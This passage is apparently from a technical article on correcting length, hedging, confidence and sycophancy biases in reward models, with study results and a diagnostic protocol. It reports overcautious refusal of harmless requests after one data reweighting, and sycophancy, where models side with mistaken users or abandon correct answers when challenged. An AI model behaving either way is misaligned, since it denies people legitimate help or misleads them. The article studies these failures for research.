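- Remove the reward model's preference for confident wording, then repeat the training with the same penalty. If accuracy falls just as far while confidence stays level, the loss didn't depend on a shift towards confidence.
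- Train with the length penalty but no reward model, and stop when answers average 170 tokens. Any loss of accuracy would then come from shortening alone.

Someone should also count refusals, which the grader would mark as wrong. Lamparth and colleagues think an increase is unlikely but did not measure it. In an earlier study they cite, a model trained with a length penalty refused too often out of caution, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Developers therefore can't assume they know which attribute will change.

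### Zero overall but not within each question

A correction can also appear to remove length bias because the developer measured it across the wrong comparisons. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two questions:

| Question | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 words | 0.5 |
| First | 200 words | 1.5 |
| Second | 300 words | 0 |
| Second | 400 words | 1 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero. But for each question the longer answer scores one point higher, and training compares a model's answer only with other answers to the same question.

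Lamparth and colleagues found this problem when they re-tested a length correction that Zeyu Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The correction fits a smooth curve relating score to length across many answers, then subtracts that curve from the scores. In the re-test, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each question, and five reward models chose among them. On AlpacaEval questions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

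The table compares the correction with removing an internal direction. The length-adjusted win rates show how often the answers chosen after each correction beat those chosen before it.

| Reward model | Correlation within questions before | After subtracting the curve | Win rate | After removing the direction | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.005 | 54.4% |
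| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | +0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | +0.041 | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve made three of the five reward models favour shorter answers instead of longer ones. On grade-school maths questions, all five favoured longer answers after the same correction, and the correlation between length and reward was larger than before for the four newer models. The consequences were mostly small, but the share of correct solutions among those chosen with the AllenAI model on maths fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

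The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because three of the re-test's authors had also developed the internal-direction method. They ran the rival correction at its standard strength without tuning it, as its original authors had done across reward models. Huang and colleagues had reported gains of roughly 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate from training with their corrected scores. The re-test therefore shows that a near-zero overall correlation is not enough, but it doesn't show that the correction never helps.

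### Where removing a direction worked

*One Bias After Another* tested the internal-direction method on several biases in the same five reward models. For length, it compared a wrong maths solution (184 words on average) with a correct one that was either concise (171 words) or verbose (477 words). The older DeBERTa model chose the correct solution much more often when that solution was verbose. Several newer models chose it less often when it was verbose, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to discourage verbosity. In both cases, removing the length direction narrowed the gap in accuracy between concise and verbose solutions without lowering accuracy on concise ones.

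The sign of a length bias can depend on the texts used to measure it. Skywork Llama 8B is among the newer models that the paper describes as overcorrected for length, but its scores correlated positively with length (0.267) on the varied questions of RewardBench 2. The correction raised that correlation to 0.305, while it reduced DeBERTa's from 0.611 to 0.067.

The method also worked for hedging. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of short answers, without changing the answers themselves. When the correct answer had the hedge and the wrong one didn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. After the correction, they penalised hedging much less. They still preferred the direct version of an answer on questions they could judge correctly, but preferred the hedged version on questions they got wrong.

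The right amount of the direction to remove depends on the model. In another test, the researchers added a confidence label of "low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that label predicted whether the model had judged the question correctly.

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
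|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full strength was best for the first model but removed useful information from the other two. A developer who tried only full strength might conclude that the method fails for AllenAI's model, even though half strength improves that model.

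These corrections had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% after. The paper's formal test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard, so passing it is a weak guarantee. The results are more reassuring for tests in which reward models selected from 64 answers. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy on maths from 62.1% to 62.8% and improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models. But none of these tests measured whether the selected answers had become, for example, more confident or more sycophantic.

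### Agreement with the user

The same method failed on sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* used only questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own, then added a suggestion from the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers could not reduce this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

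Agreement with the user and correctness are partly entangled by definition, because a correct reply has to agree when the user suggests the correct answer. A correction that penalises all agreement therefore penalises some correct replies. The attribute that needs correcting is agreement with a user who is wrong, which a reward model can detect only if it can also identify the correct answer.

Sycophancy is also correlated with length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the writer to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the writer's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement.

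This is an association, and it depends on a model judge's classification of responses as endorsements. A longer response has more room for criticism that could stop the judge from classifying it as one. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the writer, the difference in length was only 15 characters and could have been due to chance. Training with a penalty didn't clearly increase sycophancy either. When users challenged a correct answer, the trained model switched to a wrong one 58% of the time with no penalty, 65% with the smaller penalty and 60% with the larger one. Siding with someone in a personal conflict is a different kind of sycophancy, and the penalty could still have increased it.

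### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting reward models or similar training methods and found none with enough evidence to establish success by their definition. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the survey's own re-test. Another twelve reported that the corrected score produced a better model, but did not measure enough other attributes to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in the answers of a model trained or selected with the corrected score.

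The clearest failures involved changing the training data. *A Long Way to Go* balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On one dataset, this lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), researchers reweighted training pairs to reduce several biases, and accuracy on one set of easy safety comparisons fell by 44 points. They traced the loss to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had been preferred to a short refusal. Giving those pairs less weight had made the reward model favour refusing harmless requests.

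A paper that falls short of the survey's standard may still describe a correction that works. No paper can fully meet the standard, because nobody can list every spurious attribute. A more realistic aim is to show that quality improved and that a stated set of likely side effects did not appear.

### A protocol for diagnosing a reward model

The steps below combine Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations with the checks on paired rewrites. The later steps take a lot of resources, so a developer should first check whether there is a bias to correct.

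1. State the suspected bias as a specific edit that shouldn't change the score, such as repeating the conclusion of a correct maths solution. Try writing a few pairs by hand. If the edit can't leave correctness or another relevant quality unchanged, choose a narrower one.
2. Make the edit in many answers, adding the attribute to some and removing it from others. If a language model does the editing, use a double rewrite such as RATE's to cancel its general tidying. Measure what else changed, and have people judge the same pairs.
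3. Collect several answers to each question from the model that will be trained. Measure how the suspected attribute relates to the score within each question, and how it relates to other attributes, such as confidence.
4. Apply the correction at several strengths, for example a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the estimated effect. Report how much the scores vary before and after. If a correction halves every difference in score, the rankings stay the same but training behaves as though β had doubled.
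5. Use the original and corrected scores to choose the best of many answers, or to train a model briefly. Repeat this with at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another.
6. Measure the quality of the resulting answers without using the reward model, preferably on questions with checkable answers. Also measure length, stated confidence, agreement with mistaken users, formatting and refusals.
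7. If quality falls at full strength but improves at a lower one, use the lower one. If it falls at every strength, the correction is probably removing something useful along with the bias, and the developer should return to the first step with a narrower edit.
8. If another attribute changes, test whether the reward model favours it, using paired edits as before. Then repeat the training with that preference removed as well. If quality still falls, look for another cause, such as the shorter answers themselves.

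The developer should publish the results along with the list of attributes measured in the sixth step, so that others can test attributes that are not on the list.
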